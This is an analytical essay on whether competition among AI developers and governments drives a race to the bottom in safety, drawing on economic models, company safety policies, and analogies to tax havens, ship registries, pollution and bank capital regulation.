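The models so far do not quantify how many months or years competition saves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) does so for three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Safety gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

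| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
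| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

On these figures, racing makes the takeoff nearly four times as fast because a racing company requires a much larger reduction in danger before it will wait. Under a common rule, the companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by at least 0.25 per cent, which makes up for receiving profits later. A racing company requires a reduction of at least 8.3 per cent. It counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the requirement by 0.5 percentage points. The remaining increase, about 7.5 points, arises because moving sooner improves the company's chance of winning the commercial prize.

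But the 18 months and 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the pull of the prize so that racing companies would spend half their computing on capability research. The model therefore estimates how much slower development would be under a common rule if companies race that fast, but does not show that they do. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the prize accounts for 44 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 65 per cent. Both shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the prize and the companies' neglect of shared danger.

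The common rule is also close to a ban on capability research. The takeoff still finishes in 69 months only because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. The rule is not the best one for society either, because it maximises the companies' joint value without counting everyone else's losses.

Requiring more safety work reduces the risk less than one might expect. If every company must devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety, the racing companies raise capability research to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Gan therefore expects little slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

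Gan's model complicates the worry about open models. In it, if every company published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Releasing an AI model's weights some months after training falls well short of that. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

### Whether more competitors always mean more risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more on speed, and the risk rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three authors work,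 Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

The same critical number of firms determines whether giving each firm more resources improves safety. Below that number, extra computing can make AI safer because each firm has more to devote to safety as well as speed, but above it, extra computing adds to the danger. A government that restricted computing in a concentrated industry could therefore make AI less safe.

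Gan's result also depends on whether each new company adds its own danger while the existing ones remain as dangerous as before. If so, companies may spend less on capability research as their number grows. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, from one company to five, but Gan notes that this numerical result might not hold for other values.

The experimental evidence is thin. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game in which each company repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a company one step forward, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps, with a growing chance of losing everything if it won. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily as the number of players went from three to five. But some of the models could not reliably keep track of the game, so we can infer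 little about real companies from this result.

More competitors mean more risk in most of the models, but not always. The number of developers close to the front probably matters most. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, a new team changes the leader's behaviour only if it becomes the leader or the runner-up. A dozen developers a year behind may put less pressure on the leader than one developer a month behind.

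### Competitors in company safety policies

Companies have begun to make their safety rules depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests its models for severe risks and what safeguards they need. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. In 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

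The check on overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a second dangerous system adds less danger than the first. Once one developer has released such a system, each of the others can truthfully say that relaxing its own safeguards changes little. If every company reasoned this way, safeguards would gradually fall to slightly above those of the least careful developer.

A clause like this could also discourage carelessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, firms hold back partly because they know a rival would respond to a breach by racing. OpenAI's clause carries a similar threat, but it only works on a rival that would suffer if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, so it might not deter a small developer with little to lose.

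Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped a promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise dated from the policy's first version, in 2023, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

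AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), a short news briefing, reports that Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with published safety roadmaps, risk reports every three to six months and a commitment to match or exceed its competitors' efforts. In July, version 3.4 of the policy still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A company that promises only to match its rivals' safety efforts will reduce its own if they reduce theirs.

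This is the clearest case of a leading developer weakening a safety commitment and naming competition as a reason, but it only partly supports premise (4). Anthropic gave up a promise about the future, which doesn't prove that it tests its current models less carefully. It also had an interest in blaming its competitors. Most importantly, its closest rivals are American companies under much the same laws, so competition with them could produce this result without any foreign haven, and a single government could bind them all.

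Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. That supports a rule that applies to all competing companies, but a national law might be enough if the closest competitors are all in the same country.

### Restraint and safety as a selling point

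Leading AI companies sometimes hold models back despite competitive pressure. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. In 2026, Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview from general release. That gave defenders some time, but an open-weight Chinese model reportedly matched its hacking ability about five months later.

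In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its rivals should slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. Gan finds a weaker response. When one of the three companies adopts the coordinated share of research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, which by Gan's formula delays them by only about two months. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule achieves. Near the racing equilibrium, rivals slow down if the commercial prize is large compared with each company's other value, and speed up if it is small.

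The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the February change to Anthropic's policy as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such pledges worthless. Rivals who agree that pledges are worthless have little reason to slow down when a company makes another.

Competition could also produce a race to the top, because safety can win customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this works in ordinary industries. Buyers avoid unsafe products or pay less for them, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts and regulators add to the cost. Employees also care about the effects of their work. The paper also notes that being first may be worth less than companies think, because followers can learn from a pioneer's mistakes. A smaller advantage gives companies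 less reason to cut corners.

Customers can reward only what they can see, and they have little reason to pay for protecting strangers. A bank will pay more for an AI agent that doesn't leak its clients' data. It gains almost nothing if the model also refuses to help somebody else make a biological weapon, although that refusal may matter far more to the public. Competition for customers should therefore improve reliability and privacy more than it reduces the risk of catastrophe, unless a law makes developers pay for harm to outsiders.

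Companies also influence one another by example. Anthropic says it wants its approach to managing risk to be "exportable", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within eight months of its first policy. GovAI credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. This is good evidence that competition and imitation can raise standards. But the practices that spread were mostly testing, documentation and reporting, which take a company little time. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, a commitment that could have made a company lose its lead.

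### Rules that bind only some developers

It is easy to extend Armstrong and colleagues' model to include a law that binds only one team, a case they do not consider. Suppose two teams have public capabilities and full enmity (e = 1). Without a law, the leader wins with a risk of 1 − Δ, where Δ is the capability gap between the teams. If a law requires complete safety from the follower, the leader can also be completely safe and still win, so the risk falls to zero. If the law instead binds the leader, the follower can win by being just careless enough to make up the gap, and the risk is Δ.

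Binding the leader therefore cuts the risk from 90 per cent to 10 when the gap is 0.1, but raises it from 10 per cent to 90 when the gap is 0.9. The less careful follower wins in both cases, but this is dangerous only if it has to take large risks to get ahead. A follower that is close behind can win almost safely once the leader stops racing against it.

If µ is 1 and the law binds one of the two teams at random, the average risk falls from 67 to 17 per cent. With three teams, the risk starts at 75 per cent, and binding one team lowers it only to 67 per cent because the other two still race each other. Binding two lowers it to 25 per cent. Most of the benefit comes when only one team remains outside the rule. The figures come from a very simple model, but the general point is plausible, and it explains why a law covering only a few of many close competitors may achieve little.

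A distant follower is less dangerous if it does not much mind losing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Strict rules on a leader are therefore riskier when its rival is both hostile and able to take over.

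Rules rarely require complete safety, so the practical question is how much of its lead a developer would lose by complying. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and a US law adds two months of testing before each release but lets companies train the next model in the meantime. American companies would release their models six months ahead instead of eight, and none would fall behind a domestic rival, because all would face the same delay. A California law that bound only companies based there could put them at a greater disadvantage, since competitors elsewhere in the country might be only weeks behind.

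A rule that slows research itself shrinks the American lead every year. If American developers worked 10 per cent more slowly and Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would shrink by about 1.2 months a year and last more than six years. At half speed, it would shrink by six months a year and be gone in 16 months. Both periods would be longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models.

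## How governments compete through lax rules

Under premise (5) of the objection, governments respond to pressure on their companies by weakening their rules. Whether that makes sense for a government depends on how much business it would gain or keep and how much of the resulting harm its own people would suffer.

### A game between two countries

Suppose two countries each have an AI industry worth 10 a year to its host in taxes, wages and influence. Each government chooses strict or lax rules. If only one is lax, it draws business worth m from the other. Each lax country causes harm h to both, because an accident or a misused model can hurt people in either country. The table gives the payoffs when m is 4 and h is 3, with country A's payoff first.

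| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| A is lax | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B is strict, A gets 10 by being strict and 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 by being lax. If B is lax, A gets 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 by being strict and 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 by being lax. A does better by being lax whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both choose to be lax and get 4 each, when they would each get 10 if both were strict.

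Whether the other country is strict or lax, relaxing its own rules changes a country's payoff by m − h, so it gains exactly when m exceeds h. If m is only 2, a country that relaxes its rules gets 9 instead of 10 when the other is strict, and 4 instead of 5 when the other is lax. Both countries therefore stay strict without a treaty.

Developers have so far threatened to leave more often than they have left, so m is probably small for today's mild rules. But governments act on their guesses about m and h, and a government that considers an AI catastrophe very unlikely will relax its rules for a modest gain. If a government also wants to get ahead of a rival power and values faster development at home at g, it gains from lax rules when m + g exceeds h.

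The game is too pessimistic in one respect, because real governments can respond to each other. If they choose again every year and each answers a breach by staying lax for good, a government that relaxes first gains 1 that year and loses 6 in every later year. It will hold back if it values next year's payoff at more than a seventh of this year's, and most governments are surely that patient. As with competing firms, though, this only works if each can see what the other is doing. It also gets harder with more countries, because nineteen strict countries can't punish one haven by going lax without hurting one another.

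### Why small countries make likelier havens

So far both countries have suffered equally. Suppose instead that each lax country causes a total harm of 6, spread evenly across the population of both countries, and that one country has 90 per cent of that population. The large country bears 5.4 of the harm and the small one 0.6. With m still at 4, the large country stays strict and the small one relaxes its rules.

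Economists have studied a similar problem in taxation. *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries of different sizes and finds that the difference in size makes tax competition more wasteful for both. *Limits to Competition* (Agrawal, 2023) extends the model to three countries. Each country sets the tax rate that maximises its revenue, and businesses move activity to wherever the rate is lower, at a cost that rises with the amount they move. A country that cuts its rate collects less from the business it already has and more from the business it attracts. A small country has little existing business, so it loses little revenue from that business when it cuts its rate.

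The table applies Agrawal's formulas to two large countries with 140 units of business each and a small one with 20, using a moving cost that gives realistic rates.

| Arrangement | Small country's rate | Large countries' rate | Small country's revenue | Revenue of each large country | Business that moves to the small country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 17% | 29% | 11.6 | 33.6 | 48 |
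| Everyone charges 23% | 23% | 23% | 4.6 | 32.2 | 0 |
| Nobody may charge less than 23% | 23% | 31% | 12.0 | 38.4 | 32 |
| The large countries choose one rate together | 27% | 48% | 28.4 | 46.7 | 87 |

Without coordination, the small country ends up with more than three times its own business. Its revenue is about double the 5.8 it would collect by charging 29 per cent like its neighbours. It would therefore resist a common rate but could accept a minimum, because the large countries could then raise their rates and the small country would still attract business. In Kanbur and Keen's two-country model, both countries gain from any minimum between their original rates. That doesn't always hold with three countries, and in this example the small country gains only if the minimum is below about 25.5 per cent. Yaşar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*,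 also finds that a minimum can reduce a country's revenue when pre-tax prices differ between countries.

The comparison with AI fails in the last row, where cooperation among the large countries raises everybody's revenue even though far more business moves to the haven. A safety regulator would not be pleased with that result, even if a finance minister would, because the business that moved is what causes the harm.

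*Sensitivity versus size* (Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan, 2025) shows that the larger of two competing governments always sets the higher tax, but that among three or more a small one may do so, depending on how much of each place's business is close to leaving. Massachusetts has more people than Connecticut or Rhode Island, but its borders with both are densely populated, so it has more cross-border shoppers to win or lose. Among American counties that charge a higher sales tax than all their neighbours, only 16 per cent also have the largest population. *How Globalization Affects Tax Design* (Hines and Summers, 2009) notes that small open economies tend to have relatively mobile tax bases, so small size and high mobility often go together. This pattern may not hold in AI. The United States is large, but it hosts so many leading developers that a strict American rule puts more business at risk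 than a strict Brazilian one.

### When competition between governments does good

The classic case for competition between governments is the economist Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), which compares choosing a town to shopping. Parents move to towns that spend more on schools, and golfers move to towns with a municipal course. By moving, they reveal what they want from a government, which they might otherwise hide to avoid paying for it. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the better each can suit its residents. On this view, it is good for the world to have many different AI laws.

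Tiebout stated the assumptions this requires. People can move freely, know how every town taxes and spends, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so they don't need to look for work. He also assumed that what one town does has no effect on the others, which in the two-country game would mean that a lax country harms only itself. That alone wouldn't prevent a race, because with m at 4 and h at 3 both countries would still relax their rules and end up with 7 instead of 10. Tiebout avoids this by assuming that every town has an ideal size, set for example by the length of its beach, and doesn't want newcomers once it reaches that size. Attracting more business is then worth nothing, but few governments, if any, seem to believe they already have enough AI companies.

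*A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures* (Bewley, 1981) gives examples in which small changes to the assumptions lead to an inefficient outcome or no stable one, and concludes that Tiebout's idea doesn't lead to a satisfactory general theory. The idea is still a reasonable guide to rules with mostly local effects, such as whether an employer may use AI to screen job applicants, because countries can differ on these without doing each other much harm.

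The political scientist David Vogel offered a different reason for optimism, which he called the California effect. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's standards. Making one version for everybody is often cheaper, and the company may then ask its own government to adopt the stricter standard, which burdens domestic rivals that haven't learned to meet it. In the 1980s, German carmakers already built cleaner cars for the United States, which made it easier for Germany to support stricter European limits.

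*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) tested the theory on car emission standards in developing countries. Countries tended to have stricter standards if they exported more cars and parts to strict markets or had more foreign investment in their car industries. This evidence is a correlation, but it is more convincing than that from earlier studies that lumped all trade together. The effect may not extend far beyond products. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined business spending on reducing pollution of all kinds in each American state between 1977 and 1994, and found that California played at most a minor role.

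### Delaware companies and Californian cars

American company law is the usual example of governments competing through lax rules. A company can register in any state, wherever its staff work, and the state of registration sets the rules between managers and shareholders. New Jersey attracted the most large companies until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened its law and many of them left for Delaware. *Is “DExit” real?* (Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers, 2026) reports that Delaware now has about 67 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and that its tax on registered companies provides roughly 30 per cent of the state's operating budget. Most of the shareholders live elsewhere, so rules that favoured managers over shareholders would do little harm to Delaware's own residents.

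In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a $56 billion pay package that Tesla gave Elon Musk. Tesla then moved its registration to Texas, and Meta disclosed that it might leave Delaware too. In March 2025 Delaware passed a law that protects many deals between a company and its controlling shareholders from lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court upheld the law in February 2026, two months after it restored Musk's pay.

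Few companies had left Delaware. Hoggatt and colleagues counted 18 that had proposed to leave by mid-2025 and 11 that had proposed to move in, and according to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the exodus may be overstated. Delaware nevertheless rewrote its law, as premise (5) would predict. The pressure has continued. Dell's shareholders approved a move to Texas, according to Law360's *Dell Shareholders Approve Legal Move To Texas*, and Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026) describes a fall in Delaware's share of companies going public. But voters can change how states compete. After Texas elected a Democratic governor in November 2026, Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026) predicted that technology bosses would lose some of their influence over company law.

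Some scholars think this competition has improved company law. Investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers can cheat them, so managers have a reason to incorporate in a state with good law. This argument works only if the people at risk set the share price, but most people whom an AI disaster would harm own no shares in the developer.

California's exhaust limits apply to every new car sold in the state, so a manufacturer gains very little by moving from Los Angeles to Texas. More than a dozen other states have adopted California's standards, as federal law allows. But California needs federal permission to set its own standards, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling that permission for the newest ones. An AI law that applies only where a company is registered or trains its models will have the same problem as Delaware's corporate law, which companies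 can escape by registering in another state. A law that applies to sales has a better chance of working like California's exhaust limits.

### The choices open to companies and governments

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold set out a framework that allows for both outcomes. A government first decides whether to regulate what happens on its territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still serving the country's customers. The government can then tolerate the evasion or extend its law beyond its borders.

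Google evaded European copyright law by scanning books in the United States, where the courts accepted its fair use defence, and offering the results to readers in Europe. Nobody closed that gap, but when an American court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress changed the law in 2018 to cover data held anywhere. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to react this way. Within a single country, the result is no regulation, compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal.

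Competition between countries can also lead to capture, in which a government or regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. A company that saves money by moving can share some of the savings with its new host through jobs, salaries and exports. The host then has a reason to weaken its rules further, while much of the harm falls on other countries. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives.

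In a shorter account of the framework, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing European privacy law. This is too strong now, since the regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. But it had not wanted to fine the company, and did so only because a board of European regulators overruled it. A shared body that can overrule a lenient member may therefore be a good defence against capture.

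In this framework, the worldwide outcome depends mainly on how far governments disagree and how much companies lose by making different versions for different countries.

| Outcome | When it is likely | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Differences are costly, and governments want similar things | Merger review |
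| One country's rule spreads | Companies prefer a single version, and other governments don't mind | Apple's switch to USB-C chargers after an EU law |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Google and Meta leaving China |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to fragment, with occasional cooperation inside blocs, for example between the United States and Europe. They doubt that European rules will spread worldwide or that all countries will agree on common ones, because governments see AI as a matter of national security. A widespread belief that AI threatens humanity could change that, but they see no sign of such a belief.

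The forecast has held up reasonably well, although one of its assumptions looks weak. It assumed that access to data would replace computing power as the main bottleneck, but computing power is still scarce in 2026. The framework also has no numbers, so we can't use it to estimate how large a difference in rules would make companies move.

A race to the bottom could happen within several of the four outcomes, though it isn't one of them. Lancieri and colleagues worry most about harmonisation on the companies' terms, in which countries' laws end up similar because they are all weak. Someone who wants national AI laws to match therefore also has to say how strict they should be.

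### Profits that move on paper

Four older cases give some idea of how large these effects can be. Company profits are the easiest of the four to move, because a multinational can sell a patent to its own subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay it royalties without moving a factory. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018.

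The losses fell mainly on the treasuries of larger countries. Ireland, with a rate of 12.5 per cent, raised about €4.6 billion from corporation tax in 2014 and about €28 billion in 2024, excluding a one-off back-tax payment from Apple. This is very close to what Kanbur and Keen's model predicts for a small country.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15 per cent for groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a haven charges 5 per cent, the company's home country can collect the other 10. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company operates can. Even a haven that didn't sign the agreement therefore has little reason to undercut the minimum. The OECD, which hosted the talks, estimated that the minimum would raise $155 billion to $192 billion a year. It has slowed the race to cut taxes, but the United States, which has the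 most large multinationals, threatened retaliatory taxes, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from the main rules.

Model weights and rented training runs can move between countries almost as easily as patents, and a small country could profit from hosting them. Governments can respond to a tax haven by collecting the tax it didn't charge. That remedy is harder to copy for AI, because a government can't add precautions to a training run that has already caused an accident.

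### Ships under foreign flags

A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, and many countries sell registration to foreign owners. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register over 40 per cent of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. Owners can change flags in days, while their crews and the countries along their routes bear the risk. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany, France, and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil.

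In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones, without waiting for flag states such as Liberia to tighten their rules. Inspectors now check ships more often if their flags have bad records, and can ban repeat offenders. An owner who chooses a cheap flag can therefore lose a lot of money to delays. The share of these inspections that led to detention fell from about 9 per cent in 2000 to about 4 per cent in 2023. According to the insurer Allianz, the world lost more than 200 large ships a year in the 1990s and 26 in 2023. Better navigation and ship design explain some of the improvement, but port inspections, which did not require the flag states' consent, probably helped.

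Port inspectors don't check ships that avoid their ports. Hundreds of old tankers now carry Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions, often with doubtful insurance and sometimes under false flags.

European and American governments can inspect the models of any developer that wants paying customers there, whatever the law in its home country, just as they can inspect ships that use their ports. A criminal who runs downloaded weights can avoid such inspections, much as a sanctions-busting tanker does. AI inspectors also have a harder job than ship inspectors, because a dangerous capability that a model shows only in unusual circumstances is harder to find than rust. And a model could cause harm inside the company that built it, before it was offered to customers anywhere.

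### Factories and carbon

Factories are much less mobile because they need power, materials, workers and customers nearby, and pollution rules are a small part of most companies' costs. Support for the pollution haven theory, that dirty industry moves to countries with weak rules, has therefore been mixed. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. It found that the industries whose pollution costs rose most also saw the largest rise in net imports, but for the average industry, those costs explained only about a tenth of the growth in trade.

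A small average effect can hide serious local harm. In 2009, a new US limit on airborne lead took effect that was a tenth of the old one. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that the recycling of used car batteries, which are much easier to move than a steelworks, then shifted to Mexico, and that more babies near the Mexican plants had a low birth weight.

Carbon dioxide is a better comparison for harm that crosses borders, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 25 studies that modelled leakage, the share of a country's emission cuts offset by higher emissions abroad. Estimates mostly ranged from 5 to 25 per cent, with an average of 14. At that average, a country that cuts 100 tonnes still reduces world emissions by 86. Studies of Europe's carbon market have observed little leakage, partly because governments gave free permits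 to industries exposed to foreign competition. Since January 2026 the EU has also charged importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them.

Governments eventually had their own reason to cut pollution that stayed within their borders. China began a major campaign against smog in 2013 because it was harming its own cities, and fine-particle pollution fell by around 40 per cent in under a decade. No country has as strong a reason to cut carbon emissions alone, because the harm they cause is spread across the world.

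Like a steelworks, an AI data centre uses a lot of power and takes years to build. Leakage of 14 per cent would also be tolerable for many AI rules. But the factories in these studies faced modest costs, so the figures are weak evidence of what a cap on training would do. A training run may also do more harm after it moves, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted.

### Bank capital

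Banks have to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Owners prefer to put in less because they then earn a higher profit per dollar invested. Strict capital rules can lose some of their effect even if no bank moves, because borrowers can go to lenders the rules don't cover. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) measured this in Britain, where the regulator raised and lowered requirements for individual banks between 1998 and 2007, while branches of foreign banks answered to their home regulators. When British requirements rose, those branches lent more, which made up for about a third of the fall in lending by the banks under British requirements.

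A bank failure harms people in other countries, but it also does serious damage in the host country. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, took deposits from about 300,000 British savers through a branch that Iceland supervised. When it collapsed in October 2008, the British government repaid them. Iceland suffered much more, because its three main banks had assets of roughly ten times the country's yearly output and their failure caused a deep recession. A small country can thus be a haven even when h is large for it, if its government badly underestimates the danger.

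Regulators began to worry about competition in bank capital in the 1980s, when Japanese banks were expanding abroad with less capital than their American rivals. In 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard, which they could also have applied to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan and the other main financial powers soon joined the talks, and in 1988 they agreed on the Basel Accord, which required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

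The accord stopped governments from competing openly over the headline capital requirement, but banks learned to hold assets that the formula wrongly treated as safe. Governments tightened the standard considerably after the 2008 financial crisis, but they have since been tempted to compete through looser rules again. In January 2025, Britain postponed the last part of the new rules to 2027, saying it wanted to see what the United States would do.

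AI development resembles banking in that a few countries host nearly all the leading firms, a failure could harm the host as well as everyone else, and customers can switch to a less regulated supplier without anyone moving. That makes an agreement among the main hosts more attractive than in tax, where the haven simply gains. But bank regulators could check each other's progress from published accounts, and they raised the standard substantially only after a crisis, which was tolerable because banking systems recover.

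## Whether governments have weakened AI rules to compete

A list of weakened rules is not enough to support premise (5). A government that relaxes a rule to keep up with a rival will usually say so, but one that does it to please donors or undo a predecessor's work may give the same reason, because few voters object to it. Assessing the premise therefore also requires knowing when each change happened, what else could explain it, and whether it helped the developers who were supposed to be competing.

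### Washington repeals one rule and improvises others

President Biden's October 2023 order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share their safety test results. It didn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and nobody has restored it. According to Abiri, the White House called the requirements onerous and a threat to "American technological leadership".

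A week after Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI, his AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed the repeal was right, because Biden had hamstrung American companies without asking whether China would do the same. But R1 came out on the day of the repeal, so it can't have been the cause. The Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Rivalry with China was probably part of the motive, but the change of party would very likely have led to the repeal without it.

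Trump's hands-off policy lasted about 17 months. In June 2026 he signed an order for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. That month the government also used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, links the renewed attention to risk with the capabilities of recent models.

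The administration that repealed a mild reporting duty thus now has more influence over releases than Biden's order provided. Rivalry with China can explain both the repeal and the added influence. A government that sees AI as a source of national power wants its companies to move fast, but it also wants to know what their models can do and who can use them. Premise (5) covers only the desire for speed.

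Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relays a Politico report that executives at leading AI developers considered the new, improvised oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. The industry had donated heavily to Trump, expecting him to leave it alone, but was now asking for formal rules, though it may have wanted weak ones. Companies can plan around even formal rules they dislike, which is not possible when oversight comes through phone calls from the Commerce Department.

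### The attempt to override state laws

Congress has never passed a general AI law, so the states have written their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump renewed the effort with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

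The threat has not deterred many legislators. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts a record of more than 1,500 state AI bills in 2026, after 150 became law in 2025. Most bills fail, so the 2026 count measures interest more than regulation. Laws on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are a better indicator. California and New York passed such laws in 2025, and Tech Policy Press reports that 14 more states passed these or similar laws in 2026, eight of them under full Republican control. This pattern is roughly the reverse of a race to the bottom, and opponents of regulation have noticed it too. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* complains that misguided mandates are spreading from state to state.

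Colorado is the main exception. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, for example in hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it while warning that a patchwork of state laws could hold back innovation, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. That fits premise (5) fairly well, since the governor worried openly about the effect on the state's technology industry. The law has since become a test case in court for the fight between Washington and the states, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

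A federal law overriding state AI laws would not necessarily weaken the rules on frontier developers. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. No state requires audits that often. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

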